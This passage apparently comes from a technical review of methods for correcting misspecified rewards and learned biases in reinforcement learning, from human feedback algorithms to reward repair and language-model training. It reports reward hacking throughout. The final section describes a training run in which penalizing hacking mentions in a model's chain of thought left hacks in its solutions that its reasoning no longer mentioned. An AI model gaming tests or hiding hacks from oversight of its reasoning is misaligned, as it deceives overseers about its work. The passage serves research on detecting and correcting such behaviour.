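Suppose an agent playing Kangaroo would punch a monkey 90% of the time and climb 10% of the time. After the teacher marks punching "wrong" three times, the teacher's side of the calculation is 0.07 for punching and 0.5 for climbing, which has received no verdicts. The agent now punches 57% of the time, and a fourth "wrong" reduces this to 37%. But the verdicts don't change the agent's action values, so if further training on the game's reward raises its preference for punching to 99.9%, it will punch 98% of the time despite all four verdicts. Policy shaping is therefore better suited to speeding up learning from a correct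 reward than to overriding a wrong one.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with simulated teachers in tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored results on a scale where 0 is learning without a teacher and 1 is the best possible. With perfect feedback after every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 when the program treated the same feedback as reward. When the teacher commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping scored higher only in Frogger. The program was also given the true value of C, the probability that the feedback is correct, which a designer working with real people would have to guess.

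In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the test with 26 people and set C to 0.7. Pausing the game after each action avoided the problem of delayed feedback, which Griffith and colleagues had left to future work. The table shows the average score over the agent's first 1,000 games.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
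| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People did better than the simulated teacher because it was based on only one winning strategy and marked good moves from other strategies as wrong. The participants stayed silent about 30% of the time, and their beliefs about silence affected their feedback. When the researchers told them that the agent would treat silence as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371.

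The formula treats verdicts as independent, but a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. After three identical mistakes, the program would assign a 93% probability to the wrong answer.

### Standards that change

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this.

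MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated every step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats). The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and in the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. Bad dogs walked straight through the green area, alright dogs took a detour round it and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step.

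If people rate an action by its advantage, their rating should depend on what the dog usually does. The table uses made-up values of 0 for the green route, 6 for the detour and 10 for the shortest permitted route.

| Dog's usual behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Mean rating of its first step |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 − 0 = +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

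People who had seen the dog behave worse praised the same step that others punished. The ratings do not match the advantage exactly, since the alright dog should have received a rating near zero. Perhaps people punished it for failing to improve. The alright and good groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports only the broader conclusion that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour.

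A teacher whose standards change can mislead a learner that assumes they are fixed. Suppose a teacher is trying to stop a delivery robot from speeding. At first the teacher praises any reduction in speed, but later punishes a moderate speed that earned praise the week before. TAMER treats the two judgements as conflicting evidence about the same action, so its prediction falls between them. Policy shaping subtracts the number of punishments from the number of times the action was praised, and the two may cancel out as if the teacher had given no feedback.

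Weaker praise can even undo a lesson. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving it a rapid series of rewards, which TAMER added into a large total, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward.

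This happens because the update rule moves the robot's estimate toward the latest reward. Suppose the robot predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving, and then receives a reward of 1 for staying. With a learning rate of 0.6, its estimate for staying falls to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below the estimate for driving. The researchers set up this case on purpose, but people often praise an agent less once it has learned something. A teacher who corrects a bias and then gives milder approval could bring the bias back, so with TAMER, giving no feedback would be safer.

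### Praise as an advantage

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Where PPO calculates advantages from recorded rewards, COACH uses the teacher's feedback f:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more probable in state s. Even weak praise makes the action more probable, so the single reward that undid TAMER's lesson would have strengthened that lesson under COACH.

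The researchers show that this rule converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the action value minus an amount that is the same for every action in a given state. The advantage meets this condition, and so does feedback from a teacher who is equally lenient or strict toward every action in a state. For example, a lenient teacher might give +1 for the better of two actions and +0.2 for the worse, while a strict teacher might give −0.2 and −1. The difference is 0.8 in both cases, so on average the two teachers change the policy in the same direction.

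COACH handles delay by crediting feedback to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier, and it keeps a fading record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(aₜ₋d | sₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + α f e

The delay d is six steps of 33 milliseconds each, so feedback applies mainly to what the robot did about 0.2 seconds earlier. The decay rate λ determines how far back the feedback reaches. For ordinary praise and punishment, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer could reinforce an entire sequence of behaviour with a special +4 reward, which used a λ of 0.9999, so that the credit took almost four minutes to halve.

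COACH learned five behaviours on the wheeled robot in under two minutes each. In one, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave the +4 reward. The robot later went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that built on earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training, and the comparison has no performance figures, so it mainly shows that the method can work for an expert teacher.

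### Feedback as communication

The three interpretations assume different things about what people are trying to do with praise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested these assumptions in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using another virtual dog, which had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate steps, each by a different dog. The researchers also asked them which mixtures of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile, to judge each person's feedback by that person's own standards.

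By those standards, 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop that a dog could walk for a net reward. The researchers calculated that a reward-maximizing learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would get stuck in a loop with feedback from 38 of the 39. One loop took the dog along the path, back through the garden and onto the path again, for an average net reward of 1.20 on a scale where one treat is worth 1. A further experiment with 80 people had similar results, whether the scale used only words of praise and scolding or only physical rewards and punishments.

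Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate what is correct, and they describe a learner that treats feedback this way. It considers every behaviour π* that the teacher might want and asks how likely the teacher's feedback would be in each case:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × Πₜ P(fₜ | sₜ, aₜ, π*)

This resembles the methods that infer a person's objective from a push, except that the learner infers the desired behaviour directly. The learner still needs an accurate model of how the teacher gives feedback. Fifteen participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the researchers had expected. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. A learner that takes praise to mean "correct" would learn from this second group to stay on the path but not which way to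 walk.

Praise also declined as a dog improved, but it did not disappear. In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog that researchers had programmed in advance to improve and then behave perfectly for seven rounds. Afterwards, people still gave an average of about 0.43 for correct steps along the way. Feedback based on advantage would have fallen to zero by then, since the dog was doing no better than usual, while fixed labels would not have fallen at all. The loop through the garden was no longer worth significantly more than zero on average, though other loops may still have been.

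These experiments count strongly against treating feedback as reward. They don't clearly favour either alternative, because people's feedback seems to combine a judgement of the action with a reaction to the learner's progress. COACH copes better with changing standards, while policy shaping handles mistaken feedback better. People also appear to expect a learner to work out what a punishment is meant to communicate. In *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, participants expected harmless punishments that conveyed a clear message to work as well as harmful ones.

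### What a score leaves out

Even a perfectly understood score can show the agent that an action was wrong, but not which cue led to it. This limits its use in correcting learned biases.

Suppose a teacher punishes the delivery robot with −1 whenever it drives fast in the corridor, and TAMER represents this with two features, "fast" and "corridor". Both features are active each time, so their weights fall equally until each reaches −0.5. TAMER then predicts the same disapproval for driving slowly in the corridor as for speeding elsewhere, although the teacher objects only to the speed.

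The teacher can resolve this by praising slow driving in the corridor with +1. The only weights that fit both kinds of feedback are +1 for "corridor" and −2 for "fast", so only speed is penalized. Staying silent when the robot drives slowly would not have worked, because TAMER ignores silence. In Pong, however, a teacher would need a version such as LazyEnemy to provide this contrast, because following the paddle and following the ball almost always lead to the same move in ordinary play.

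Suggesting an action gives an agent more information than judging its last one. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that choosing one of eight actions conveys three bits of information, while "right" or "wrong" conveys one. They asked 20 students without experience in machine learning to help an agent in MountainCar. Ten judged its last action, and ten told it whether to accelerate left or right. The suggestions were about twice as accurate as the judgments, and the students who made suggestions helped on more than twice as many steps.

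Delay probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. In MountainCar, the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late suggestion is still right. A late verdict applies to the agent's next action, which may be different. Sixty-six percent of the verdicts were positive, so the agent also received less feedback on its mistakes than on its successes. The difference in accuracy might be smaller in a task where the best action changes quickly.

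A suggested action still does not identify the misleading cue, so the teacher needs to add something to the score to do that, such as the marks on the picture in EXPAND or the spoken explanations in QuickLAP. Zhang and colleagues describe another option for agents that choose a goal first and then the actions to reach it. The teacher supplies the right goal if the agent chose the wrong one, and otherwise corrects only the wrong actions. With this feedback and reinforcement learning for the individual actions, an agent learned the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from far less experience than ordinary imitation needed.

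This kind of feedback would suit CoinRun, where the agent jumps over obstacles skilfully but heads for the wrong place. A teacher could reject the goal without discouraging the jumps. But an ordinary CoinRun agent has no separate component that chooses goals, so a designer would have to build one before the teacher could correct it.

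## Repairing the reward function

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points instead. The game's score favours this, so the direct remedy is to change the reward.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. Because the route to the top zigzags, their program works out which floor the kangaroo is on and rewards movement left or right accordingly. It also gives a fifth as much reward for each pixel climbed. Their inspectable agents completed the level in every test with this reward, but neither these agents nor conventional ones did without it.

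The corrected agents also earned more points under the game's own scoring, averaging 4,050 compared with 2,777, so the uncorrected agents had not found the best policy even for the reward they were given. Some of the improvement may have come from easier learning rather than a better goal, and the researchers had also removed features and actions they considered irrelevant. Designers can add rewards that speed up learning and are guaranteed not to change the goal, but such rewards cannot repair a wrong goal.

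### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

Researchers call it reward shaping when a designer adds rewards to guide learning. It can backfire, as when a simulated bicycle earned rewards for riding towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that never has this effect. The designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

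F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after Φ(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded and the state that ends the game has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

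The same cancellation applies to action values and state values:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the advantage of every action is unchanged. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that these equations hold for any policy, including a bad one early in training.

The benefit is faster learning. If the potential of each state equaled its value under the best policy, all the new values would be zero, and the agent could choose well by looking only at the next reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this bonus makes the same updates as one without it that starts with the potentials added to its action values. The bonus therefore acts as an initial estimate of the values, which the agent corrects with experience.

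Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, could make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Why a repair has to give up the guarantee

The guarantee preserves whatever behaviour the reward already favours, even if that behaviour is wrong. Suppose the agent can punch monkeys indefinitely for 2 points per step. Rescuing the joey, which is 50 steps away, earns 100 points and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.99, and the designer makes the potential increase by 10 with each step towards the joey. The table shows the returns of three policies.

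| Policy | Game score only | With potential-based bonus | With reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punch on the bottom floor forever | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Climb and rescue the joey | 61 | 61 | 456 |
| Climb, then punch beside the joey forever | 121 | 121 | 516 |

With the potential-based bonus, the agent collects extra reward on the way up and then loses it, either all at once if it rescues the joey and the game ends, or at 5 points per step if it stays nearby. Punching on the bottom floor is therefore still the best policy.

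The last column uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which rewards progress and subtracts nothing at the end. This makes the rescue worth more than staying on the bottom floor. Delfosse and colleagues' reward was of this kind, so it could change which policy was best. It could also have introduced a new fault. In this example, the agent does best by climbing to the joey and punching monkeys beside it instead of rescuing it, because the added reward is for the climb, and the rescue earns less than the punches the agent would give up. The agents in the real game did rescue the joey, but the form of the reward did not guarantee it.

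Adding a reward can also correct a shortcut when the original reward was right. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. They wanted to speed up learning, since a random agent needs about 2,230 steps to win a point. With the new reward, an agent just starting to learn made a winning shot about every 820 steps. They also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent's paddle.

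This correction may have a drawback. The shots that beat the opponent come off the outer 3 pixels at either end of a 16-pixel paddle, so a reward that is highest when the ball meets the middle slightly discourages them.

### Marking bad behaviour and saying why

Delfosse and colleagues wrote their rewards as formulas, which requires someone who can say precisely what they want. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, a method that learns a penalty from examples of what the user dislikes.

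After the agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, the program shows the user the ten runs that scored highest under the current reward, because an exploit is most likely to appear in these. The user marks a stretch of unwanted behaviour, a few steps long, and explains the objection by naming a feature, an action or a rule. For a self-driving car that keeps changing lanes, the feature could be the car's sideways position. A rule could be that a shop should not order stock more than five times a week.

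The program makes 10,000 copies of the marked stretch. It keeps whatever the user named, with slight variations if it is a continuous quantity, and randomizes the rest. A neural network learns from these copies to predict N, the number of times the user has marked behaviour like the agent's last few steps. In the next round of training, the reward is in effect

r = R(s, a) − λN

where R is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent keeps misbehaving, the user marks the behaviour again and the penalty grows.

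One of the test tasks shows why repeated marks can be necessary. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step forward, but turning on the spot has no penalty, so it learns to turn forever. Suppose the goal is eight steps away and an episode lasts 50 steps. Walking to the goal scores −7 and turning scores 0. With λ = 0.1, one mark against four turns in a row deducts about 4.7 points per episode from a turning agent, so turning is still better. A second mark raises the penalty to 9.4, which makes walking better.

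In this task, the agent learned to perform about as well as one trained on the true reward after the simulated user had marked an average of three stretches. The shop task took an average of 4.3. A motorway task took 123, because a car can weave between lanes in many ways. The simulated users applied a fixed rule without mistakes. Gajcin and colleagues did not report a version without explanations, so the results do not show how much marking the explanations saved.

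Choosing the penalty strength λ also required trying several values in each task, and the best one ranged from 0.1 to 2. The values were compared using the true reward or a direct count of the unwanted behaviour. A real user would have to judge the penalty's strength by watching the agent.

### Learning from comparisons

A user can often tell which of two recordings is better without being able to mark or explain the fault. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). Jiang and colleagues' ICoPro also combines a faulty reward with human corrections, but it needs a teacher who can name a better action.

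PBRR keeps the proxy reward and adds a correction g, which a neural network learns:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The idea behind repairing a reward function is that a hand-written one is usually right about most things and badly wrong about a few. Learning those few corrections should take fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

To learn from comparisons, the program needs to know how a person's choices depend on the reward. Like most methods of this kind, PBRR uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(τ) is the total discounted reward of a recording τ, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

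P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(τ₂) − r(τ₁)])

If two recordings have equal rewards, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A recording whose reward is 2 higher than the other's has an 88% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is 6 higher has a 99.8% chance. The program can therefore search for the rewards that make the person's actual choices most probable.

Many corrections can explain the same choice. Suppose a recording of an agent punching monkeys has a proxy reward of 10 and a recording of an agent climbing has 4, but the person prefers the climbing. To make that choice 88% probable, the program has to change the difference between the two rewards by 8. It can do this by raising the reward for climbing, lowering the reward for punching, or both.

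PBRR decides between these options with the function it minimizes:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(τ_preferred)²]

L_pref is low when the corrected reward makes the person's choices probable. The λ₁ term penalizes any correction to pairs that the original proxy already ranked as the person did, which protects the parts of the reward that seem right. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the λ₂ term penalizes corrections to the recording the person preferred. The table shows its effect on the example.

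| Correction | Reward for punching | Reward for climbing | g(τ_preferred)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise climbing by 8 | 10 | 12 | 64 |
| Change both by 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Lower punching by 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

PBRR is therefore biased toward lowering the reward for the bad behaviour. This suits cases where the proxy reward is too high, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say is true of most known examples of reward hacking. Both penalties shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough comparisons can override these assumptions.

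### Choosing what to compare

A comparison is informative only if the two recordings differ in a way that matters, so PBRR takes one from the agent's current policy and the other from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. The reference policy can be mediocre as long as it does not have the same fault. After each round of comparisons, PBRR learns a new correction from all the choices so far, trains a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeats. If the new policy has found another exploit, the next round includes recordings of it.

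Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks in which agents were known to exploit the reward.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | What the agent did | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules | Ignored the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Put the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
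| Directing self-driving cars | Measured average speed | Blocked a slip road so that traffic on the motorway stayed fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes as watered if the agent stood at a sprinkler | Stayed at the sprinkler | 361 |

They compared it with five other methods. One kept the proxy reward and penalized the agent for moving away from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with such a penalty and one without. The other two learned a correction to the proxy in the ordinary way, again one with the penalty and one without.

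After two rounds, PBRR did much better than all five methods in every task except traffic, where it matched ordinary learning from scratch. No method did significantly better than PBRR at any point after the first round. PBRR's policies also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. With a randomly initialized reference policy, PBRR still matched or beat the other methods. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

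Both parts of PBRR contributed to its performance. Replacing its loss with the ordinary preference loss made performance lower and much less stable in all four tasks, partly because the program rewarded the reference policy's mistakes. Adding PBRR's loss to the two other repair methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in the traffic task.

PBRR also did best in the insulin task, even though a complete repair there had to raise some rewards as well as lower others, because the proxy penalized good treatment for being expensive.

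A program simulated all the preferences from the true reward, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that PBRR assumes. Real people may choose differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's choices between short clips depended less on the rewards collected than on how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. To reduce this mismatch, they mostly used whole runs rather than clips.

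The number of comparisons would also be a problem for human teachers. Two rounds of the tomato task take 722 comparisons, or about two hours at ten seconds each. Two rounds of the lockdown task take 12,482, which would be about 35 hours at the same speed, and a person would need more than ten seconds to judge a simulated pandemic. But each round of that task uses only 158 different recordings, so a person might be able to rate each one instead of comparing them in pairs.

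In theory, a policy that has stopped changing from round to round is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that the preferences contain no errors and reflect how far each run falls short of the best possible, and that the corrected reward agrees with every preference. The program must also find the best policy for each corrected reward, which ordinary training may not do. The guarantee is modest when the reference policy is poor.

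### Penalties that spread

A penalty for bad behaviour can also discourage harmless behaviour that resembles it. In the Kangaroo example, a penalty of more than about 1.4 points per punch would make rescuing the joey the best of the three policies. With a penalty above 2 points, each punch loses the agent more points than it gains, so the agent has a reason to avoid punching even a monkey that blocks its way. A designer who doesn't know these values could easily choose a penalty that is too high.

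Gajcin and colleagues saw signs of this on the grid, where raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 did not make the agent learn faster. They suspect that the stronger penalty also discouraged good behaviour. This could be because the agent observes its position, orientation and goal, but not its previous actions, so it cannot distinguish the fourth turn in a row from the first. The value it learns for turning is an average over both cases, so the penalty also lowers the value of a single useful turn.

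The user's explanation can also make a penalty too broad. In the motorway task, the simulated user objected to more than two lane changes in five steps and named the car's sideways position as the reason. The program therefore randomized everything else, including the positions of other cars. The penalty network learned to penalize weaving regardless of traffic, so it would also penalize a driver who weaves to avoid a crash. Gajcin and colleagues showed that lane changes fell to the intended level, but they did not report separately whether crashes increased.

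PBRR's penalty on unnecessary corrections gives some protection, since it keeps the correction near zero on recordings that the proxy ranked correctly. But the penalty applies to the total correction over a recording, so a wrongly lowered reward at one step can cancel out a wrongly raised reward at another. It also does not directly affect situations that appear in none of the recordings.

### A new exploit after each patch

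One repair can make another necessary, as it did in Skiing. The agent received the added reward at every step, so it learned to stop between the flags, where it could keep collecting the reward. Delfosse and colleagues then added a reward for speed. With the final version of both rewards, the agents averaged −6,530 points, compared with −4,336 for people, −17,098 for random play and −23,004 for agents without the extra rewards.

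They noticed the fault because they could see the agent standing still, but some exploits appear only after much longer training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. The policies stayed as good or improved in the traffic and lockdown tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The repaired reward was accurate for the policies that had appeared in the comparisons, but further training apparently produced behaviour that it still rated too highly.

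A designer who plans to keep training an agent after a repair should therefore keep collecting comparisons. The recordings also need to include behaviour the agent doesn't currently show, because a method that searches only around the old exploit can get stuck. In the tomato task, another repair method compared runs that all headed for the sprinkler. The simulated teacher preferred the runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the method raised the reward for that part of the grid. The next policy went there again, and the agent never explored the tomatoes in the other half. PBRR avoided this because its reference policy went elsewhere.

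### Misreading the reason for a preference

A learned reward can rank every recording as the person did and still reward the wrong thing. In the tomato task, one program learned a reward from scratch using about 1,800 comparisons. Runs that visited more tomatoes had always won their comparisons, so the program learned to reward the agent every time it entered a square with a tomato. The true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato. The new policy stayed at a single tomato and collected the learned reward repeatedly.

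A learned reward can also contain a shortcut, like the one in Pong. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to fetch a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can predict all the person's choices from colour alone, but it will later prefer a small red box to a large blue one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes how reward models for chatbots can similarly rely on the length or style of an answer.

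More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because size and colour always vary together in them. In Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, the person adds a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that the program uses to represent recordings. The program splits each recording's representation into two parts, one along that direction and one at right angles to it, and calculates a reward for each. It then learns to predict the person's choice from the reward for the first part. In one version, it also learns to give the two recordings equal rewards for the second part.

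The researchers trained reward models on simulated robot tasks in which size and colour coincided, then swapped the colours. ReCouPLe's models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from the comparison methods. On new tasks, policies trained with its rewards performed up to twice as well. The method depends on the stated reason being the real one. If a person says "large" out of habit when they care about the colour, the reward model will learn to ignore the colour.

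An agent can also explain its reward function to a tester, who checks the explanation. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a self-driving car that learned from recordings in which drivers stopped for people walking dogs. No dog appeared alone, so the car may have learned to stop only if a person is present. The tester picks a familiar situation, such as a person with two dogs, and the agent reports how much each feature contributed to the reward there. A low contribution from the dogs reveals the problem without anyone staging a dangerous encounter. The agent then explains an alternative reward function, the tester says which of the two explanations is closer to the right one, and the agent updates its reward function.

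If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one perfectly corrected explanation reveals all the weights. Choosing between pairs of explanations takes longer. In an idealized case, each choice halves the range of possible rewards, so ten choices eliminate 99.9% of it. In experiments on five small tasks, Mahmud and colleagues used 64 choices for simple rewards and 256 for complex ones. By then, more recordings no longer helped because they contained no new kinds of situation.

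The form of the explanation mattered greatly. In the dog-walking task, an agent with the true reward lost an average of 2.00 points. The agent lost 4.19 when it learned from recordings alone, and 2.01 when the tester ranked explanations that showed whether each feature raised or lowered the reward. When the explanations showed only how strongly each feature mattered, the agent lost 15.6, far more than with no explanations. From these, the tester could confirm that dogs were important to the reward, but not that the car should stop for them.

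## Correcting habits in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The state is the text so far, starting with the user's message (the prompt), and the policy assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Before this stage, the model learns by imitation, first from ordinary text and then from example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a program scores them. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model that has learned from people's choices between answers. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the usual objective for a prompt x and an answer y:

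maximize E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, and D measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, the model as it was before this stage. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

The teacher in this setting is usually a team of engineers, who can change a reward, a dataset or the model's instructions. They often first have to work out which of many rewards caused the habit.

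### The goblin habit

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such correction. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so in November 2025 OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

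The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. With Nerdy selected, the model had instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is almost 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

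The instructions explained part of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward that stood out was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

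This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in answers written with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. The same network writes both kinds of answer, so a change that training makes for one can carry over to the other. Developers also sometimes reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, which can strengthen the effect by making any tic in those answers more likely. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins many times, and the team also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

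OpenAI made four corrections.

| Correction | What it changed | Effect on the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The instructions users could select | Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Later reinforcement learning | Ended the original incentive |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Later training | Left fewer examples to imitate |
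| Adding an instruction to Codex | The text that GPT-5.5 receives | Discourages goblins while the instruction is present |

GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. The released model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added the instruction. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention these creatures.

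The bias had therefore spread from one personality into the model's general style, and the instruction in Codex hid it but did not remove it from the network. The changes to the reward and the data address the cause, and OpenAI expects them to make the model less likely to mention goblins. Its account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after these changes, so it is not yet evidence that they removed the habit.

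Removing the bonus for creatures would probably not be enough to correct a model that already had the habit, because an answer with a goblin would then earn the same reward as an equally good answer without one. The β term makes correction even harder, because it penalizes any movement away from a reference model that may have the same habit. Brown and Young's maze agents showed similar persistence, keeping old preferences through a second stage of training.

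A penalty on creature words would discourage the habit, but it would also affect answers to people who ask about pigeons. Filtering the data has the same drawback. The team found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every mention of an animal would have removed useful text.

OpenAI could find the responsible reward with a word search because this habit consists of particular words. Most unwanted habits are harder to count. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures how strongly different training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could help a teacher choose which reward to fix, if someone can first recognize the trait reliably.

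### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can reveal a bad habit that would be hard to spot in the answer, such as a plan to switch off the tests instead of fixing the code. Penalizing the model whenever its reasoning contains such a plan might therefore seem sensible.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally also applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

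During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the correction was working.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the much larger drop in hacking terms would mostly reflect a change in how the model wrote about its hacks.

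Google also examined a comparable run from after it had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Two small runs are not enough to estimate the size of the effect in a released model, but the penalty clearly concealed the bias, which itself seems to have grown.

For example, suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 60% of the time, while a hack always passes. Suppose also that the designer deducts 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a hack.

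| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hack that the reasoning mentions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hack that the reasoning does not mention | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more reward than a hack the model openly discusses, as the designer intended. However, a hack the model doesn't mention still earns more than either. Without the penalty, both kinds of hack earned the same reward, so training did not favour silence.

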